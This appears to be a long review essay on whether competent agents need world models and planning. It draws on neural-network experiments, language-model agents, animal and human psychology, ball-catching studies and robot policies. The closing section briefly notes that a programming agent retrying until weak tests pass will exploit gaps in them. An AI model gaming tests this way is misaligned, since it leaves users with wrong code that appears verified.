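The reply also doesn't hold for the networks trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. So the network that gave the best directions had one of the worst maps. Both networks did have a "goal compass", a set of activations that gives the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it. In a city built on a grid, such a compass and plenty of familiar routes are enough to get a taxi most of the way to its destination.

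The random-walk network has a compass too. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. They found no mechanism in the network that compares routes. If there is none, the network has an accurate transition model but doesn't plan with it.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data.

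Vafa and colleagues then trained the model briefly on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, to see how it would generalize from little data. The task should have been easy if the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search produced Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

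The force test has a weakness. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so the transformer could infer very little about it from the positions. The comparison model was at an advantage because it had the masses. The missing masses can't fully explain the transformer's results, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the transformer could work out from the positions.

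The same method gave poor results for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on millions of games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike in new tasks, and worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues count this against the network, but Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in a taxi network that had an accurate map. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't show that a network lacks an accurate map.

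*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than any other two. It learned the rough order of the bins but not the fine detail, and without accurate distances a network has little chance of finding a law about distance. More bins also require more data, and in a simplified test, learning an equally good map took about 2.2 times as much data when the number of bins doubled.

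Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise in training to stop errors from accumulating. Their network learned to fit ellipses to orbits, as Kepler had. They report that it represented forces rather than ellipses when they restricted it to the most recent positions. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law but not enough to fit an ellipse.

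Fitting an ellipse is enough to predict a planet's motion, so the original network could do it without learning Newton's law. The law would matter for choosing actions, such as when to fire a spacecraft's engine, because it still holds after the engine fires and the old ellipse no longer describes the spacecraft's path. A taxi network that has mostly learned routes has a similar problem when it is forced to take a detour.

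### Why these networks don't contradict the theorem

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent with low enough regret over many goals encodes an accurate model of its environment. The taxi network trained on shortest paths looks like a counterexample, because it can head for thousands of destinations and nearly always arrives, but has a poor map.

The same legal turn at the same intersection in Manhattan always leads to the same place, so every transition probability P is 0 or 1. The theorem's error bound contains the factor P(1 − P), so the bound is zero for any goal depth above 1 and any δ below 1. A network that met the regret condition would therefore have to encode the map perfectly.

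The taxi network doesn't meet the theorem's condition. "Reach this destination" is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The proof needs goals with several steps and a choice between alternatives, and the network can't be given such a goal because its input holds only an origin and a destination. Even for plain destinations, its regret is low only while it follows routes it chose itself. The orbit network isn't an agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

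The theorem requires agents to be good at every goal, while these networks are good on average. But in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the query still worked on agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered model improved as the agents managed longer goals at an average regret of 4%. So for agents like these, which planned with a learned model, good average performance may be enough for the query to work if the average covers many goals with several steps. The taxi network's average, however, covers one kind of goal on familiar routes.

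Language models receive a much wider range of goals than a taxi network, so they may come closer to meeting the condition. Nobody has measured their regret over such a range, and the older evidence isn't encouraging. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one fixed answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for compression. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

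### Asking the model what would happen

Several groups have tried to improve language-model agents by making them predict before they act. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Shibo Hao and colleagues used one language model both to propose actions and to predict the situation each would lead to, while a tree search explored the results. This is explicit planning with a language model as the predictor. On puzzles about stacking blocks, a model with 33 billion parameters using this method did 33% better, in relative terms, than GPT-4 did by just writing out its reasoning. The search needed many calls to the model for each puzzle, and the puzzles' few simple rules made prediction unusually easy.

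Web pages are much less predictable. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model describe what a page would look like after each of several possible clicks, then rates the descriptions and picks the most promising click. On one set of web tasks, this raised the success rate from about 18% to about 24%. A search that tried the clicks on the real site did slightly better, at about 26%, but trying clicks on a real site can have unwanted effects, such as placing an order.

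*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), by Kai Zhang and colleagues, uses prediction only in training. The agent tries its own actions in situations from expert recordings and observes the results. In one version, it learns to predict those results before it learns to imitate the expert. In the other, it writes an explanation of why the expert's action turned out better than its own. Both versions generally did better than imitation alone across eight environments, and neither needed rewards. Both do require somewhere safe for the agent to try its inferior actions.

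This kind of training should also help with the problem of the porters. A robot that has chosen corridor A itself, and sometimes found the door locked, learns what happens when it makes that choice.

The later systems Zhu describes also take these two approaches. WebEvolver and WebWorld use a separate model as a simulator, while others train the policy itself to predict. Reinforcement World Model Learning uses reinforcement learning to make the predicted results more accurate.

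Some evidence suggests that the benefit of prediction comes mostly from training. Zhu describes a robot system, Fast-WAM, that learned to predict future video frames together with actions but stopped predicting frames when it acted. It performed about as well as similar systems that kept predicting them. This resembles the result for MuZero, where most of the benefit of planning came during training. It supports the claim that learning to predict is an efficient way to become competent, and counts against the claim that a competent agent has to simulate outcomes before each action.

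Better prediction doesn't always lead to better action. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small taxi networks, one of which was also trained to predict its own next internal state. With the extra training, a probe could read the result of 95% of turns from the network, up from 82%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

### Games without instructions

Most of these tests used tasks that resembled the training data. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests what agents do in unfamiliar surroundings. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at release scored 0.50%. In September 2026, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes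 on its moves.

Such fast progress makes it hard to argue that language models can only act competently in situations they have encountered before. A player would score well if it learned the rules of each game and planned with them, or if it had absorbed habits from thousands of similar games, such as trying every button and repeating whatever changed the score.

The harness also matters a great deal. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. Because the model was the same, the 37-point gap can't come from a difference in what it had learned. Some of what looks like a failure to plan may therefore be a failure to keep track of what has happened.

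Researchers can't tell how the model plays from its score alone. They could change one rule halfway through a game and see whether the model revises its whole approach at once or relearns it move by move. They could also edit the predictions in its written reasoning, as with the hospital robot, and see whether its next move changes.

### The case that language models don't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a longtime researcher in automated planning, is probably the best-known sceptic of the claim that language models can plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argue that language models can't produce reliable plans or check them on their own. In their view, a model retrieves approximate plans that resemble those in its training data. They recommend having the model suggest plans and a separate program check each one and report any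 errors back to the model.

The strongest evidence from Kambhampati's group comes from blocks-world puzzles in which they replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but kept the rules the same. This change doesn't affect a conventional planning program. Language models that had solved a good share of the ordinary puzzles solved almost none of the renamed ones, which suggests that the models depended heavily on familiar wording.

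The results improved when models started to write out long reasoning. In September 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It did much worse on puzzles that needed 20 or more steps, and conventional planners solved all of them faster and at far lower cost. The group acknowledged a large improvement but said the model was still far from reliable. The model is now two years old, so these figures don't show the limits of current models.

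Kambhampati's group has since questioned whether the written reasoning does what it appears to do. In 2025, they trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search program. Networks trained on steps from unrelated mazes found solutions about as often as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes more often. The written steps evidently helped without describing a search of the maze in question, which is good evidence against reading a chain of reasoning as a literal account of how a model reaches its answer. But those networks learned by copying steps they were given. Large reasoning models are also rewarded for correct answers, which favours writing that helps them reach those answers, though it may not make that writing an accurate description of how they choose.

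Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Kambhampati requires a plan that is guaranteed to work, as a conventional planning program can provide. The definition used here includes planning done badly. A model that writes down 9 minutes for A and 6 for B, and takes B because of those numbers, has planned even if the 9 was wrong. A model that fails at long or renamed puzzles could be failing to compare consequences, or it could be comparing them using poor predictions. The renaming tests can't distinguish these two explanations, since unfamiliar words could easily make a model's predictions worse.

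Zhu observes that many robot systems built around a learned predictor look only a short way ahead and are closer to reactive control. Language models have no separate world model, but they can spend extra computation on dividing a task into parts and exploring alternative strategies. This runs against the usual view that systems with world models plan and language models react.

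## Evidence from animals and people

Psychologists were already debating in the 1920s whether animals plan. A common view was that a rat learns a maze purely by reinforcement, meaning that food strengthens whatever turns led to it. This view, which describes something close to model-free learning, implies that a rat that never finds food learns nothing about the route.

### A maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this view in 1930 in a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. Hungry rats went through the maze once a day while the experimenters counted wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until day 11. By day 12, it made about as few errors as the rats that had found food every day.

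These rats had evidently learned the layout before they had any use for it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman concluded that rats build a "cognitive map". The experiment is good evidence that rats encode a model of the maze, but it doesn't show that they use the model to compare routes.

What rats do before food is introduced also affects how fast they later learn to find it, according to experiments described by Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. Rats whose early visits always ended at the future food site later learned faster than rats that explored for just as long but left the maze from arbitrary places. In a pool with a hidden platform, rats used to a platform in the wrong place were at first slower to find the right one than rats new to the pool. A neutral map would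 probably have helped the rats more evenly.

### Spoiling the reward

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test that separates habit from goal-directed choice:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The experimenters take the lever away. The rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection that makes it ill, until it refuses to eat them. Other rats get the pellets and the illness at separate times, so they still like the pellets.
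3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenters count the presses.

The third step leaves out the pellets because otherwise the rat could learn to press less just from their nasty taste. Without them, the rat has a reason to press less only if it connects the lever with pellets and pellets with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but Adams found that rats given much more training pressed about as often as rats that still liked the pellets.

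An action can start out goal-directed and become a habit that persists after the goal changes. Like a habit, the hospital robot's card still sends it down corridor B after the staff ask for quiet. The shift from goal-directed action to habit has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts.

### The two-step task

Pressing a lever for food involves predicting only one step. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task with two steps. A person first chooses between two symbols. The first symbol leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the second symbol does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, and each option's chance of paying money drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

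Suppose someone picks the first symbol, reaches the blue screen, which that symbol rarely leads to, and wins. Reinforcement makes them more likely to pick the first symbol again. A planner would instead favor the second symbol, because the blue screen now looks better and the second symbol leads there more reliably.

| Last trial | Reinforcement favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same symbol | Same symbol |
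| Unusual screen, win | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Usual screen, no win | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, no win | Other symbol | Same symbol |

The 17 participants showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for model-free learning and 39% for planning. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning alone. Daw and colleagues suggest a form of amortisation, in which a planner in the brain might train the habit system, which could then act on the planner's recommendations without planning again.

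The planning pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because someone could produce it without predicting anything, by following the rule "after a win on blue, pick the second symbol". *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also shows that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free agent produce the pattern. As *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes, the original task gave people no incentive to plan, so their reliance on reinforcement is little evidence of what they would do if they had one.

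### Habit, or planning with the wrong model?

The reinforcement pattern is ambiguous too. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) argues that many people who appear to act from habit are planning but have misunderstood the task. When participants got more detailed instructions, their choices showed little or no simple model-free influence.

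In an early version of this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), participants heard a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained why they sometimes ended up in the unusual place. The median weight on planning was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in other researchers' replication with 206 people.

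The researchers also simulated planners with mistaken models. One planner learned at a rate of 0.8 from results on the usual screen but only 0.2 from results on the unusual screen. A win on the usual screen therefore made it much more likely to repeat its choice, while a win on the unusual screen made it only slightly more likely to switch. On average, winning made it more likely to repeat its choice, so the standard analysis classified it as partly model-free, although it always planned.

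The strong version of this claim has not held up well. When another group repeated the carpet experiment with 59 people, they again found a mixture of strategies, even after excluding participants who had misunderstood the instructions. The better instructions seem to increase planning, but they don't reliably eliminate the effect of reinforcement.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task without telling them anything about how it worked. In the first of several 300-trial sessions, the volunteers' choices looked model-free. By the third, only 10 of them were clearly using a model. Explaining the task then greatly increased planning. The researchers also tested whether three kinds of planner with mistaken beliefs could explain the early choices, and all three fitted worse than the standard models. This counts against the idea that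 the volunteers were planning badly, though a planner could make many other mistakes.

Even in the first session, people responded faster after the usual transition (399 milliseconds on average) than after the unusual one (514 milliseconds). They had learned which screen to expect but weren't yet using this knowledge to choose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) report a similar result in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*. So people, like networks, can encode a model without using it to make decisions.

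### Storing where things lead

An agent can also respond flexibly without simulating anything step by step. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state in future if it carries on behaving as usual. For a current state s and a future state s′, the entry is

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ × I(sₜ = s′)],

where I is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a state is then

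V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

summed over all states s′, where R is the reward in each. If a reward changes, the agent only has to multiply and add again.

Successor representations could account for much of the evidence above. Menezes and colleagues let simulated agents with these representations explore a maze for 50 trials without reward. The agents then found the reward faster than those that started fresh, and exploring towards the future reward site helped most, as it had with rats. This makes sense because the representation is a table of where the agent tends to go. Such a table could also explain devaluation, since the value of pressing the lever falls as soon as the value of the pellets does. It can also imitate planning in the two-step task, because the rewards there drift while the transitions stay fixed.

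Experimenters have to change the transitions to distinguish the successor representation from planning. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a test. Suppose people learn that picture 1 leads to 3 and then 5, which pays $10, and that picture 2 leads to 4 and then 6, which pays $1. They then see new sequences that start at 3 and 4, without revisiting 1 or 2. In one condition, 5 now pays $1 and 6 pays $10. In the other, the payments stay the same, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. In both conditions, picture 2 is now the better place to start.

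A planner responds correctly to both the changed payments and the changed sequence. A purely model-free learner responds correctly to neither, because it has had no new experience of starting at 1 or 2. An agent with a successor representation handles the changed payments but not the changed sequence, because its table still has 1 leading to 5.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. This fits the successor representation better than pure planning or pure habit. But people still adjusted partly when the sequences changed, so they probably combine stored expectations with some planning. Engineers have built a version of the successor representation, called successor features, into artificial agents.

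The successor representation makes predictions, but it is a poor substitute for a planner's model. It averages over the agent's usual behaviour, so it can't predict what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

### Catching a ball

A baseball fielder has to run to where a ball will land while the ball is still in the air. The fielder's brain might work out the landing point from an estimate of the ball's speed and direction, but a fielder can also get there by following a simple rule.

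The ball's image can be pictured moving up a vertical glass screen in front of the fielder. According to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, the ball will reach the fielder if the image rises at a steady speed, pass overhead if it speeds up, and land in front if it slows down. The fielder therefore runs back or forward to keep the image's speed steady, a strategy called optical acceleration cancellation.

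The rule works because, ignoring air resistance, a fielder standing where the ball will come down sees its image rise at a constant speed. A ball in the air for T seconds is ½gt(T − t) above eye level at time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). The height of the image is proportional to the ratio of the ball's height to this distance, which is gt/(2v) and so grows steadily with time. The fielder doesn't need to know g, v or T.

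For example, a ball that travels horizontally at 10 metres a second and stays in the air for 4 seconds lands 40 metres away. The image heights below are for a screen 1 metre from the fielder's eye.

| Fielder stands at | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 | Stay |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 | Run forward |
| 35 m | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 | Run back |

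In 1995, Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed another rule, which also covers balls hit to one side. The fielder runs so that the ball's image moves in a straight line.

All these theories predict similar paths for successful catches, so they are hard to tell apart by watching ordinary catches. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The participants, whom the Los Angeles Times (2010) describes as 12 experienced players, moved as optical acceleration cancellation predicted. Their movements didn't fit the straight-line rule or trajectory prediction. William Warren told Brown University (2010) that the finding conflicted with popular theories that people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

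The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that fielders predict the landing point once and run there, but weaker evidence against the idea that they keep updating their predictions. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of such updating and found that under normal gravity it predicts almost the same paths as an extended version of the acceleration rule. To distinguish the two, they made virtual gravity 10% stronger or weaker. People's paths changed in ways that the predictive model could reproduce but the rule couldn't, even with extra adjustable parameters.

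That is a good test, but it had data from only 11 people and used an unusual task. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come down. Knowing that the ball would disappear may have encouraged them to predict.

Prediction seems more useful when a fielder can't keep watching the ball or has to decide whether to chase it. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) report in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people don't use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can catch a ball. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* cites an argument that great fielders such as Willie Mays look at the ball, run flat out to the landing point and wait there. A fielder who used optical acceleration cancellation would arrive just as the ball did.

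The two accounts may be compatible. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model by Boris Belousov and colleagues that treats catching as an optimal control problem under uncertainty. In this model, the familiar rules are optimal when the catcher has time to keep watching the ball, and the catcher relies on prediction when time is too short.

Even a fielder who predicts the landing point isn't necessarily planning. The ball comes down in the same place whatever the fielder does, so the prediction doesn't involve comparing the results of different actions.

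Studying how people catch balls also can't show that catching requires prediction. If people catch by following a rule, then prediction isn't required. Even if they predict, a robot could still catch the ball by following the rule. Rodney Brooks built robots that work on roughly this principle.

### How far ahead people plan

Board games are a better place to look for planning, because the effect of a move depends on what both players do next. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a form of four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. That is far too many to memorise, but beginners can learn the rules quickly.

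Van Opheusden's team fitted a search program to people's moves. The program scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising continuations first, and sometimes overlooks a feature. The team estimated each player's planning depth from the version of the program that best matched that player's moves, and checked the program against response times and eye movements. Stronger players planned further ahead, in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones.

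Practice replaced planning with habit in Adams's rats, but not in game players. This may be because a rat with a lever faces the same situation every time, while a player keeps meeting new positions. Skill at recognising good positions also makes search more effective, so practice can improve both recognition and search.

Beginners seem to plan much less deeply than experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) contrasts a simple model of how people approach unfamiliar games with an expert model, based on van Opheusden's, that searches about five moves deep. How far people look ahead also depends on the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people traced a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles. In others it led to a dead end, and solving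 them required planning up to eight gems ahead.

These experiments are good evidence that people plan, but not that competent play requires planning. The searchless chess transformer plays very well without planning, but it was trained on 15.3 billion evaluations. A person studying one every second, without sleeping, would need about 485 years to get through them. Planning may be the only way for a person to play that well within a lifetime of practice.

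## Ways of acting that do without a planner

A machine can be competent without planning in more ways than a person can, because it can practise for far longer than a human lifetime and engineers can build skills into it by hand. Some of these ways involve no prediction. Others use a predictor but let another mechanism or a person choose the action.

### Feedback and reflexes

A feedback controller measures how far something is from where it should be and acts to close the gap. Thermostats, cruise control and much of an aircraft's autopilot work this way, usually without any learning. To keep the hospital robot in the middle of a corridor, an engineer could write the rule

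steering = 2 × gap + 1 × rate of change of the gap.

If the robot is 0.1 metres off the centre line and the gap is shrinking by 0.2 metres a second, the two terms cancel, and the robot stops turning before it reaches the line. The second term makes the rule slightly predictive, because a gap that is shrinking fast will soon close. The fielder's rule for catching a ball is similar.

Feedback works well with a new target or a heavier load because the controller keeps correcting. It fails when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. For example, a robot that only steers towards the ward will press against the locked door for five minutes.

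Rodney Brooks combined many such rules in one machine. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot can use the world as its own model by sensing it repeatedly. One of his robots had three layers of control. The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the top one picked a distant spot and headed for it. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and higher layers could override lower ones. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between the fingers, so it could grasp a can without a signal from the arm.

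Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners covered a floor without a map by bouncing off furniture, though later models make maps. Engineers usually have to add or rewrite a layer to give such a robot a new goal. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in 1991 that the approach wouldn't extend to activities that depend on things beyond the reach of the senses, which would include a lock the robot can't see from the pharmacy.

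### Policies learned by practice

Reinforcement learning can produce much better reflexes than engineers can write. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A trained network turned estimates of the drone's position and speed directly into commands. The team used prediction only in training, in a simulator they had corrected with data from real flights. Human pilots could often carry on after a crash, but the team had not trained Swift to do so.

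A policy like this usually needs retraining when the goal changes. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, remove part of that problem. For each of several policies it has learned, the agent stores the total amount of each relevant feature that it expects to meet. Let the features be minutes in corridor A and minutes in corridor B. With the lock on, the robot's stored totals are (9, 0) for the route through A and (0, 6) for the route through B. To choose, it multiplies the totals by the current weights:

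- If every minute costs 1, A scores −9 and B scores −6, so it takes B.
- If the ward asks for quiet and minutes in B cost double, A scores −9 and B scores −12, so it takes A.

The robot adapts to the request for quiet at once, as a planner would, without predicting the trip step by step. This is very close to planning, since the robot compares the expected results of two routes. But it can't recalculate the totals without making more trips. If a wet floor adds 4 minutes to route B, the stored figure stays at 6 until the robot has made those trips.

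### Copying people

Most general-purpose robot policies now learn by imitation. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a network trained on images and text, and then learns from recordings of people operating robots. Given camera images and an instruction, it outputs movements.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that has no step for comparing alternatives. The model has about 5 billion parameters. It outputs 50 small movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model processes new camera images. On most of the company's robots, this takes at most half a second. Training makes the model more likely to output the movements that the recorded robot made, given its camera images and the prompt.

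The system built by Ai and colleagues can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry. It also folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the team had no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as ten experienced human operators using that robot to fold shirts for the first time (80.6%). The team reports success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and are 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They note that nobody can say exactly which tasks are unfamiliar, because the training data are so varied that they may include related skills.

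The robot can't do long new tasks on its own. It fails when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person can talk it through the steps ("open the air fryer"). The team then trained a second policy to give those instructions, and it did roughly as well as the person. The person had done the planning, and the second policy learned to give the resulting instructions without planning again.

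Mistakes can also compound in imitation. A small mistake can take the imitator into a situation that the expert never entered, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the imitator's total shortfall relative to the expert can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Ai and colleagues reduce this problem by training on failures and human corrections as well as good demonstrations.

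### Asking for a good outcome

If the recordings include bad performances, the policy needs a way to distinguish them from the ones it should copy. Lili Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2021 with the Decision Transformer. It trains on recorded sequences that pair each action with the total reward that followed. A user then enters the total they want, and the network outputs the action that tended to go with that total. For example, the robot might start with a target of −6 and have −4 left after two minutes in the corridor.

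This works badly when good results depend on luck. If nobody knows in advance whether the door is locked, a robot asked for a 4-minute trip will still take A, because every 4-minute trip in the records went that way. This robot makes the same mistake as the one that learned from footage of the porters.

Diffuser, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates a whole trajectory of states and actions at once. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps until they look like a recorded trajectory. A separate estimate of the reward can guide each step towards better results. Janner and colleagues called this planning, and with that guidance it resembles LeCun's planner, which also revises a proposal to improve its predicted score. A version that only generates a trajectory to match a requested outcome is closer to the Decision Transformer.

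Current robots still use both ideas. In π0.7, each training episode has labels for its length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that about 15% of the recorded episodes reached. In a laundry test, adding poorer recordings improved a version trained with these labels but could worsen one trained without them.

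In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues extended Diffuser's approach to video. One network generated a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, and a second worked out which movements would produce that video.

### Robots that picture the future

Policies that build on this idea are called world-action models. As *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains, they adapt a video model and train it on future images as well as on actions. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the usual design as

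p(actions | view, task) = ∫ p(video | view, task) × p(actions | view, task, video) d(video).

The video factor doesn't take an action as input. The robot generates a video of the task going well, then works out how to make that happen. It doesn't predict what would follow from each of several actions, so this isn't planning, and the video generator isn't a planner's predictor.

Generating video of the future is slow, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether a robot needs to do it while acting. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, a policy that generated video before choosing its movements succeeded 91.3% of the time, and one that did both together succeeded 90.6% of the time. A policy that had learned to predict video but didn't generate any when acting scored 91.8%. One that never learned to predict video scored 83.8%, and it succeeded only 10% of the time in a real towel-folding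 task. The benefit of video prediction therefore seemed to come almost entirely from training, as the earlier evidence on Fast-WAM also suggested.

In later tests, this held only for familiar tasks. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared matched policies under new conditions. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) did the same with DROID, a large and varied set of recordings from real robots. All the policies in the table learned to predict video, but only some used predicted video when acting.

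| Test | Pictures the future when acting | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, nothing to learn from | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after video without action labels | 69.9% | 5.9% |
| Unfamiliar simulated settings (Kapoor and colleagues) | 96.7% | 9.2% |
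| Unfamiliar tasks on a real robot | 80.0% | 13.3% |

There are reasons for some caution about the very large gaps in the last two rows. Kapoor and colleagues used only three tasks in each setting, with 20 trials per task, and when they repeated the comparison on a different benchmark, the gap was only 3 to 7 percentage points. Both teams were also proposing a replacement for Fast-WAM. But the direction is the same in every row, and it fits the maze results, where policies that matched a planner on familiar layouts fell behind on new ones.

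The robot hardly needs the finished video. A video generator starts with pure noise and cleans it up over ten or so passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped after the first pass, when the predicted future was still noise, and kept nearly all the benefit. Replacing the noise with zeros, however, cut success on new tasks from 97.2% to 9.8%. The benefit apparently comes from what the network computes as it begins to construct a future. Kapoor and colleagues also used amortisation, but for the prediction rather than the choice. They trained a network to do the whole process in one pass, and it came close to the success rate of full video generation with about a sixth of the delay.

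A policy can also be robust without a video predictor. π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, trained on far more robot data than most of these models. In Zhou's comparison, it scored 84.4% on the test with changed scenes, higher than every world-action model. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5 and 69.5% for LingBot-VA, a world-action model that also trained on a lot of robot data. π0.5 was also the best at folding real towels in Yuan's study. It fell far behind at learning new tasks from video alone, because a policy of this kind can't train on video without action labels. It succeeded 9.4% of the time on tasks it had no data for, while LingBot-VA improved from 15.2% to 71.1% after training on video of them.

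Two other comparisons give limited support to prediction. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that training VLAs to anticipate future images improved them, but the best method depended on the length of the task, how much the scene changed and the number of demonstrations. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), world-action models often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less. The paper describes this evidence as associative rather than causal, partly because its labels for the models' internal features are uncertain and it tested only publicly released models in simulation.

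*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested planning itself by having a VLA propose eight courses of action and a learned predictor pick one. Success on 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar objects. An untrained predictor made the robot perform worse, so the gain came from prediction. With new kinds of object or motion, success stayed near zero with or without the predictor, because none of the eight proposals was good.

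### Trying it and seeing

An agent can act and observe the result instead of predicting it. Programming agents, for example, write a change, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The agent needs some skill at proposing changes, but running the code shows exactly what each change does.

If one attempt in five succeeds and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work well when each takes a few seconds and the agent can undo it, but they are a terrible way to choose a drug dose. The hospital robot can try corridor A and turn back at the locked door, which takes 4 minutes, but if the medicine spoils after 7 minutes, the robot has no time for a second attempt.

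The method also depends on good tests. A wrong program can pass weak tests, and an agent that keeps trying until something passes will find the gaps in them, much as search finds the flaws in a predictor. Someone has to write new tests when the goal changes, but the agent needs no update when the world changes, because it doesn't rely on a stored description of the world.

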